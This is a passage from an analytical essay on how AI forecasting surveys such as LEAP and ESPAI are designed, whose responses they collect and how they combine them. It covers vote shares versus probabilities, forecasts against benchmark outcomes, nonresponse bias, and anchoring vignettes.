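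The descriptions affect more than this one question because the institute also uses progress scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked about the harm AI might do in specific scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports growth forecasts that assume rapid progress. Two economists who interpret "rapid" differently can give different growth forecasts even if they agree about economics.

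### A vote share is not a probability

The dispute also exposed a plain error. Murphy and colleagues had first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario being the best match. But the question had asked for a percentage of panelists. Two invented respondents show the difference:

| Respondent | What the respondent believes | Predicted share for rapid | Chance that most panelists choose rapid |
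|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Exactly 30% of panelists will choose rapid | 30% | 0% |
| Omar | There is a 30% chance that all will choose it and a 70% chance that none will | 30% | 30% |

Both write 30%, but Nora is sure that rapid will lose the vote, while Omar gives it a 30% chance of winning. Omar's figure is the average of the shares he thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood: 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 0% = 30%. It equals his probability that rapid wins only because he expects the panel to be unanimous.

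If panelists might disagree or make mistakes, the predicted share can be far from the respondent's probability of rapid progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it does not. These are titotal's numbers for a similar example. The predicted share is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Solving the same formula for the probability shows that, with those voting habits, a predicted share of 23% implies a 4% chance of rapid progress. If the respondent instead expects 70% of panelists to choose rapid when it happens and 5% when it does not, the same share implies a chance of about 28%. The published average is compatible with both probabilities because LEAP asked for one overall share, not for the shares respondents expected with and without rapid progress.

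Some respondents probably misread the question. David Mathers, a panelist, wrote in the discussion that he thought it asked how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. Even those who read it correctly had to choose which number to report. According to titotal, the institute scores answers by their squared error, which rewards the average of the possible shares, so Omar should write 30%. If the institute scored by absolute error, he should write 0%, the share he considers most likely.

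By 2 December the institute had reworded the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. That is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it how likely experts think rapid progress is.

Ezra Karger, the paper's senior author, defended the design in correspondence with titotal. He argued that a question about the panel's vote will have an answer in 2030, so the institute can score forecasters and reward accuracy. It also lets stubborn experts separate their own opinion from what they expect colleagues to say. Karger added that several pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings, and titotal accepted that one flawed question did not invalidate the rest. But titotal proposed a better set of questions. Experts would first state how likely each scenario is, then how likely the panel is to choose it,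 and finally what share of panelists would agree with them if it came true. The first answer could not be scored, but readers would learn what the experts believe.

### When most panelists will agree that AGI exists

LEAP's question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because it concerns an event that will either happen or not. In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Respondents then gave a year, assuming this would happen.

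The question uses the LEAP definition of AGI described earlier, which compares a commercial system with professionals at the 90th percentile in 2025 and allows it to cost up to five times as much as they do.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming a majority does agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

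Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century. Multiplying each of the experts' later percentages by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between the last two rows, in about 2057 if it rises steadily. This date is approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. But a seven-year difference is large enough to matter when comparing LEAP with the ESPAI surveys, whose combined dates have no such condition.

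The announcement is also ambiguous about which definition of AGI the 2050 date belongs to. Its footnote defines AGI by top human performance, with no price limit or vote. The date most likely belongs to the 90th-percentile definition, because the main text gives the full question and its results. The institute does not explain the mismatch, which may be left over from an earlier draft. Anyone who attaches the date to the footnote's definition would be claiming that experts had forecast when AI would outdo the very best people.

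### The panel as judge

Letting a panel decide avoids having to compare AI with professionals at thousands of tasks, which checking LEAP's definition directly would require. Panelists can weigh whatever evidence exists, including evidence that nobody thought of when the question was written. They can also dismiss a system that meets the letter of a definition through a trick. A vote gives a clear result even when Jensen Huang says that AGI has arrived and Gary Marcus says that it has not.

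The disadvantage is that respondents must forecast the panel's opinions as well as AI progress. If panelists are slow to accept AGI, the majority will form years after the system exists, and the experts' dates for AGI itself should be earlier than 2050. If panelists are easily impressed, the majority could form before AGI exists. If support rose from 48% to 52% in a year because a few sceptics had left the panel, AGI would "exist" for the purposes of the question, although no AI system had improved.

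The mix of judges also affects the result. Computer scientists make up 40% of the experts in the original mix, so even if they all agreed that AGI exists, they would need more than a sixth of the other experts to join them for a majority. Including economists and policy experts may make sense because the definition concerns work in every desk occupation, but they could vote based on what they have read about AI rather than what they have tested. For a forecast that runs to 2100, most of the voters will be people who have not joined the panel yet.

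LEAP's definition limits how far opinions can drift because it always compares AI with professionals of 2025. The scenario question has long descriptions but no rule for combining them, so answers depend much more on personal judgment. For near-term progress, the institute relies mainly on questions that don't need a panel vote, some of which already have answers.

### Forecasts against events

On several of these questions, AI has progressed much faster than the median panelist expected:

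| Subject | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

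The FrontierMath result comes from Todd, who is a LEAP panelist. When the panel made its forecast, the best score was 19%, and 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030. AI reached 90% more than four years before that date.

The programming result looks just as dramatic but has less evidence behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected for 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem solved adds almost 7 points to the score. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

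The experts' two forecasts about software tasks are hard to reconcile, even without knowing the results. On METR's measure, AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours when Wave 8 began, so the median forecast for the end of the year implies that this length would double about every seven months. Yet the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which implies doubling only about every three years from 2027 on. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sudden slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. In October 2026, Todd thought his forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. If he is right, AI will begin 2027 less than half a doubling short of eight hours.

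Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved when 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by the end of 2040. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%.

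On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, members of the Lean community certified that the proof was correct and proved the original hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

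The proof is consistent with a forecast of 60% by the end of 2040, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance had been the same every year, that forecast would imply only about 7% by the date of the proof. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027 and calls his forecast "woefully off". The experts who gave less than 30% for 2040 did worst, and those who gave more than 81% did best. But one event is a small sample, and a forecaster can be right about mathematics for reasons that do not apply to other fields.

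LEAP could still record a different answer under its rules. The answer is "No" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

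Clay's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Clay has not awarded the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that a computer check is not enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The prize rules also require a suitable publication and a wait of at least two years.

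LEAP asked for reports of a solution, not for a prize, so Clay could satisfy the rule well before it makes an award. If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for the award anyway, the correct answer for the end of 2027 will be "No", more than a year after the proof. Todd's 7% would then score very well because of a quirk of the rules, not because the forecast was good.

### A group that came closer

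Forecasters do not always underestimate AI benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a separate survey, run by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve in 2025. These are their median forecasts for the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
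| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The group was less accurate on other questions. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

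AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, so its respondents were unusually interested in AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch compared this half with the rest and found that the two groups had forecast 2025 about equally well, which gives no evidence that people who expect human-level AI soon understand AI better. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

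### What the misses mean for the date of AGI

Experts expected AI to take almost six years to go from 19% to 75% on FrontierMath, but it took at most a year and a half, about a quarter of the time. If everything happened four times as fast as they expected, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to six, and most panelists would agree that AGI exists by 2032. This calculation assumes that the error in a short-range forecast also applies to a long-range one.

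That calculation assumes that the same kind of progress leads to AGI. LEAP's definition requires success in *every* desk occupation, so the date of AGI depends on the slowest one. Suppose AI masters 95 of 100 occupations in five years instead of twenty, but the last five still take 24 years because the work has no clear goals or quick feedback. Nearly all the short-range forecasts would have been far too slow, but the date of AGI would not change.

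People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about AGI. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how useful an AI with high benchmark scores would be in real work, so a year of benchmark results can do little to show who is right.

The misses are also related, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Riemann hypothesis all involve problems whose solutions a computer can check. If companies found a good way to train models on such problems, that one advance could explain all three misses. The misses would then be strong evidence about mathematics and programming but much weaker evidence about management or nursing.

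Still, forecasters who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress on benchmarks should move their dates earlier in light of these misses. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across 38 of that tournament's short-range questions on AI and other risks, so replacing the experts with superforecasters would not obviously have helped.

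LEAP's panelists have begun to raise their estimates of AI's impact. In Waves 1 and 8, nine months apart, they estimated its impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages cover the same people, the rise is a real change of opinion, though a modest one. It also came before the largest surprises. The panel gave its date of 2050 in spring 2026, months before AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and Alpöge released his proof.

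## Who is asked and how their answers are combined

LEAP asked the same people about AI's impact twice, but most surveys recruit new people for each round, so a change in the results may only reflect a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included both new researchers and people who had answered in 2016. The newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, about the same as the 2016 respondents had. But the returning respondents moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, a shift that a comparison of only the new samples would have missed.

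### Whom the organisers invite

AI Impacts selects experts for ESPAI by writing to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI venues, which since 2023 has consisted of five conferences and a journal. For the latest round, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), according to Portfolio.hu. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

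This rule gives the organisers little chance to favour people who agree with them, but it misses researchers who do not publish. AI Impacts thinks staff of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Their absence may not affect the median much. If 100 of them joined the 1,580 and all gave very early dates, the new median would fall at about the 47th percentile of the old answers. Their absence matters more to anyone who thinks they know something the others don't and wants to see their answers separately.

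People also select themselves before any organiser contacts them, because someone who thinks AI has little future is unlikely to make a career of it. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, and a higher response rate would not correct this.

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups in 2012 and 2013, which makes the effect of recruitment easier to see. The dates below are for a 50% chance of machines that can do most human professions:

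| Group | Invited | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2092 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2073 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2097 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2072 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2081 |

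The overall median is the same as the AGI conference group's, while the other three groups had medians eight to ten years later. The AGI conference group made up 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the responses. Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise the conferences that the first two groups attended, so people in those groups knew who was asking, and they were much more likely to reply. Anyone in two groups answered once but was counted in both.

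The groups disagreed more about what would happen next. Assuming such machines exist, the median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years, while the median among the most cited authors was 50%.

A February 2026 survey went to a much narrower group, the participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public, and the middle half of these gave years between about 2032 and 2037 for a 50% chance of AGI. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle half of answers about the automation of all tasks or occupations ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. The definitions differ and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but who answered probably explains much of the difference between a range of five years and one of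 more than 75.

The leaders may agree because they have thought about the question far more than most researchers. Only 7.6% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Selection and shared arguments could also explain the agreement. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 has less reason to work on its dangers now, and people who meet at summits read and discuss the same arguments. Fifty-nine similar answers from such a group are much weaker evidence than 59 similar answers reached independently.

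The leaders could also have been unsure of their dates despite the narrow range, which measures only how far apart their medians were. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. A hundred people with exactly his views would all give the same median, so the range of their medians would be zero even though each of them was this uncertain.

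### People who never opened the survey

Grace (2024) presented ESPAI's 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter called lilly objected that only 15% of the researchers had answered, and argued that those unconcerned about AI's risks might not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The commenter also pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%.

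The 85% who are missing did not all leave at the same stage:

| Stage in 2023 | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

Dropping out is a small problem here. Even if the 5% who started but did not finish all left before the date question and would have given later dates than everyone else, the true median would be at about the 53rd percentile of the published answers. Dropping out is a bigger problem for the 2022 round, which 27% of respondents did not finish. The same extreme assumptions would put its true median at the 68th percentile.

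The 15,189 researchers who never opened the survey are a bigger worry. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have stayed away because of questions about extinction. If such questions put many researchers off, more respondents should also have quit when they reached those questions. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, which attracted people who had no strong interest in the subject.

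This is a good defence of the answers about risk, which were lilly's concern, but a weaker defence of the dates. The invitation hid the topic of extinction but mentioned AI progress, so a researcher who considers all talk of human-level AI a waste of time could easily guess what the questions would be about and delete the email.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered in the same discussion how large the bias could be. If people worried about risk were three times as likely to answer, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction would represent only about 20% of researchers. He found a factor of three implausible because even the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were about a factor of 1.5.

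His method also works for dates. If the half of researchers with the earliest dates are 1.5 times as likely to respond as the other half, they will supply 60% of the answers, so the true median is at the 60th percentile of the sample. With a factor of three, it is at the 75th. Adamczewski reports that when the 2023 respondents named the number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20 and the 85th percentile was 50. If the answers in between follow a skewed (lognormal) curve, the corrected median would be about 25 years with a factor of 1.5 and about 36 years with a factor of three. The second correction is about as large as the effect of asking for probabilities instead of years, and the first is smaller.

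Some of the bias also runs the other way, toward later forecasts. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than other respondents.

lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried that sum the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. lilly found this hard to believe. The *FAQ* still lists much higher payments to some respondents as a way to measure the bias, and this would be the most useful next step. If people who respond only for a large sum give the same dates as everyone else, there is less reason to worry about those who never respond.

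### What Anthropic's staff and the public agree on

Surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggest that the choice of people matters more for some questions than for others. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults in August, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll in the same month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* adds the answers about scientific studies:

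| Belief | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out a study on its own by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |

The first row is close to a placement question, and the two groups gave the same answer. The other rows are about dates, and on those the groups were more than 50 points apart. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff.

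IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* mentions possible reasons for the gap, including the staff's larger budgets for AI tools and their access to unreleased models. But TecnoAndroid argues that if better access explained the whole gap, it should also have affected the staff's view of present AI. Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in high expectations, though that would equally give them a reason to exaggerate what AI can already do. The groups seem to differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve. The staff have watched AI change their own work, and they may be right about the speed or may be generalising from an unusual workplace.

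The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey found a similar pattern in spring 2026. Experts, superforecasters and the public were up to nine years apart on when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks. But when they were asked for the longest task AI would complete by the end of the year, their medians were all between 3 and 3.5 hours.

Who is asked may therefore affect placements less than it affects dates, at least when the question names a task. The evidence is limited. Two groups can both answer 25% for different reasons, for instance if some of the public overrate AI because they have never checked its work. The agreement may also disappear when the question is vague. Students and senior researchers gave very different answers when Højer and colleagues asked whether language models were "intelligent".

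Public expectations can change quickly. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, but the two polls cannot show whether the release caused the rise.

### From ten answers to one

Once the answers are in, organisers usually publish their median or their mean. Here are ten invented answers from each of two panels that placed today's AI on a scale from 0 (a system that can do one task) to 100 (AGI):

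| Panel | Answers | Median | Mean | Third-lowest to third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90 | 55 | 54 | 25–85 |
| United | 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 55, 55, 55, 60, 60 | 55 | 54 | 50–55 |

Both panels have the same median and the same mean. In the united panel, half of the people answered 55 and the rest answered within 10 points of it. In the split panel, nobody answered within 24 points of 55, so a newspaper that reported "experts think AI is just over halfway to AGI" would describe a view that none of them holds. The last column shows the difference.

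The median of a split panel is also unstable. If the person who answered 30 changes to 80, the median rises from 55 to 80, while the mean rises only from 54 to 59. On a scale that ends at 100, one member of a ten-person panel can move the mean by at most 10 points.

Dates have no such limit, so a few extreme answers can make their mean useless. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median number of years to a 50% chance of full automation was 70, among people who named years. Adamczewski gives the mean as about 784,000. AI Impacts had entered "never" as 100 million years, and fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce that mean. Choosing the mean over the median can also reverse a comparison. The most cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom expected human-level machines ten years later than the AGI participants did by the median, but one year earlier by the mean.

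AI Impacts avoids the problem by averaging probabilities for each year, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla. This average barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. Adamczewski gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%, although that expert now considers the event ten times less likely. Converting the probabilities to odds and taking their geometric mean instead gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But a single answer of 0% makes that result zero, however many people disagree, and ESPAI's fitted curves contain many values indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

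Adamczewski found that ESPAI respondents were split over full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster having probabilities near zero and another near 100%. These values come from fitted curves, which may exaggerate the split. He found no such division over HLMI. He recommends publishing the range of the middle half of responses alongside any combined figure. When both questions were pooled, the median expert gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048, but the middle half ranged from 1% to 60%.

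### When one person's 60 is another's 40

Two experts can agree about every ability of today's AI and still give it different numbers, because they use the scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, a strict judge may reserve numbers above 50 for systems that hardly ever fail and answer 40, while a generous one may give 60 to anything useful. The discussion so far has assumed that a number means the same thing to everyone who gives it.

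Political scientists and health researchers have faced the same problem. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues proposed a solution in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). In surveys, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. The researchers also asked respondents to rate how much say invented people had, based on short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an invented person who could not vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the same invented people, Mexico ranked above China.

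A survey about AI could describe two invented systems and have every expert rate them before rating a real one. One, the "assistant", writes routine letters as well as the average clerk and can do little else. The other, the "colleague", does every task in half of all office jobs as well as the average person in those jobs.

| System rated | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 30 | 10 | 20 |
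| Colleague | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Best public AI today | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Dana and Eli are 20 points apart on today's AI, but both place it between the assistant and the colleague. Dana and Fay both answer 60 but disagree, because only Fay thinks today's AI is beyond the colleague. Averaging the last row would count Dana and Eli's different use of numbers as a difference of opinion, and would miss the disagreement between Dana and Fay.

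The simplest method in King and colleagues' paper uses only the order of the ratings. With two vignettes, the rating of today's AI can fall in five places: below the lower vignette, equal to it, between the two, equal to the higher one, or above it. An analyst could also calculate that Dana and Eli both put today's AI three quarters of the way from the assistant to the colleague, but this assumes that each of them spaces the numbers evenly.

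The correction depends on two assumptions. First, people must apply the same standard to the described systems as to the real one. An expert who has seen a chatbot invent a source may judge it more harshly than a described system with no listed faults. Second, everyone must understand the descriptions in the same way and see them as levels of the same thing. This is difficult on a scale that mixes capability with generality. If one vignette were a superhuman game program and the other a mediocre office assistant, experts could disagree about which ranks higher. The ratings would then show that experts weigh the two properties differently, but they would no longer provide a common standard. Organisers could avoid the problem by using separate scales for capability and generality, each with vignettes that differ only in the property being rated.

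None of the major AI surveys, from Müller and Bostrom's to ESPAI and LEAP, appears to have used anchoring vignettes. LEAP gives panelists shared descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, but they choose among them instead of rating each one, so it is impossible to tell from their answers who is strict and who is generous. ESPAI would be a convenient place to try vignettes, because AI Impacts already gives different questions to random groups of respondents, and King and colleagues' statistical model requires vignette ratings from only a sample. If AI Impacts kept the same vignettes in every round, it could also check whether researchers had become stricter as AI improved.
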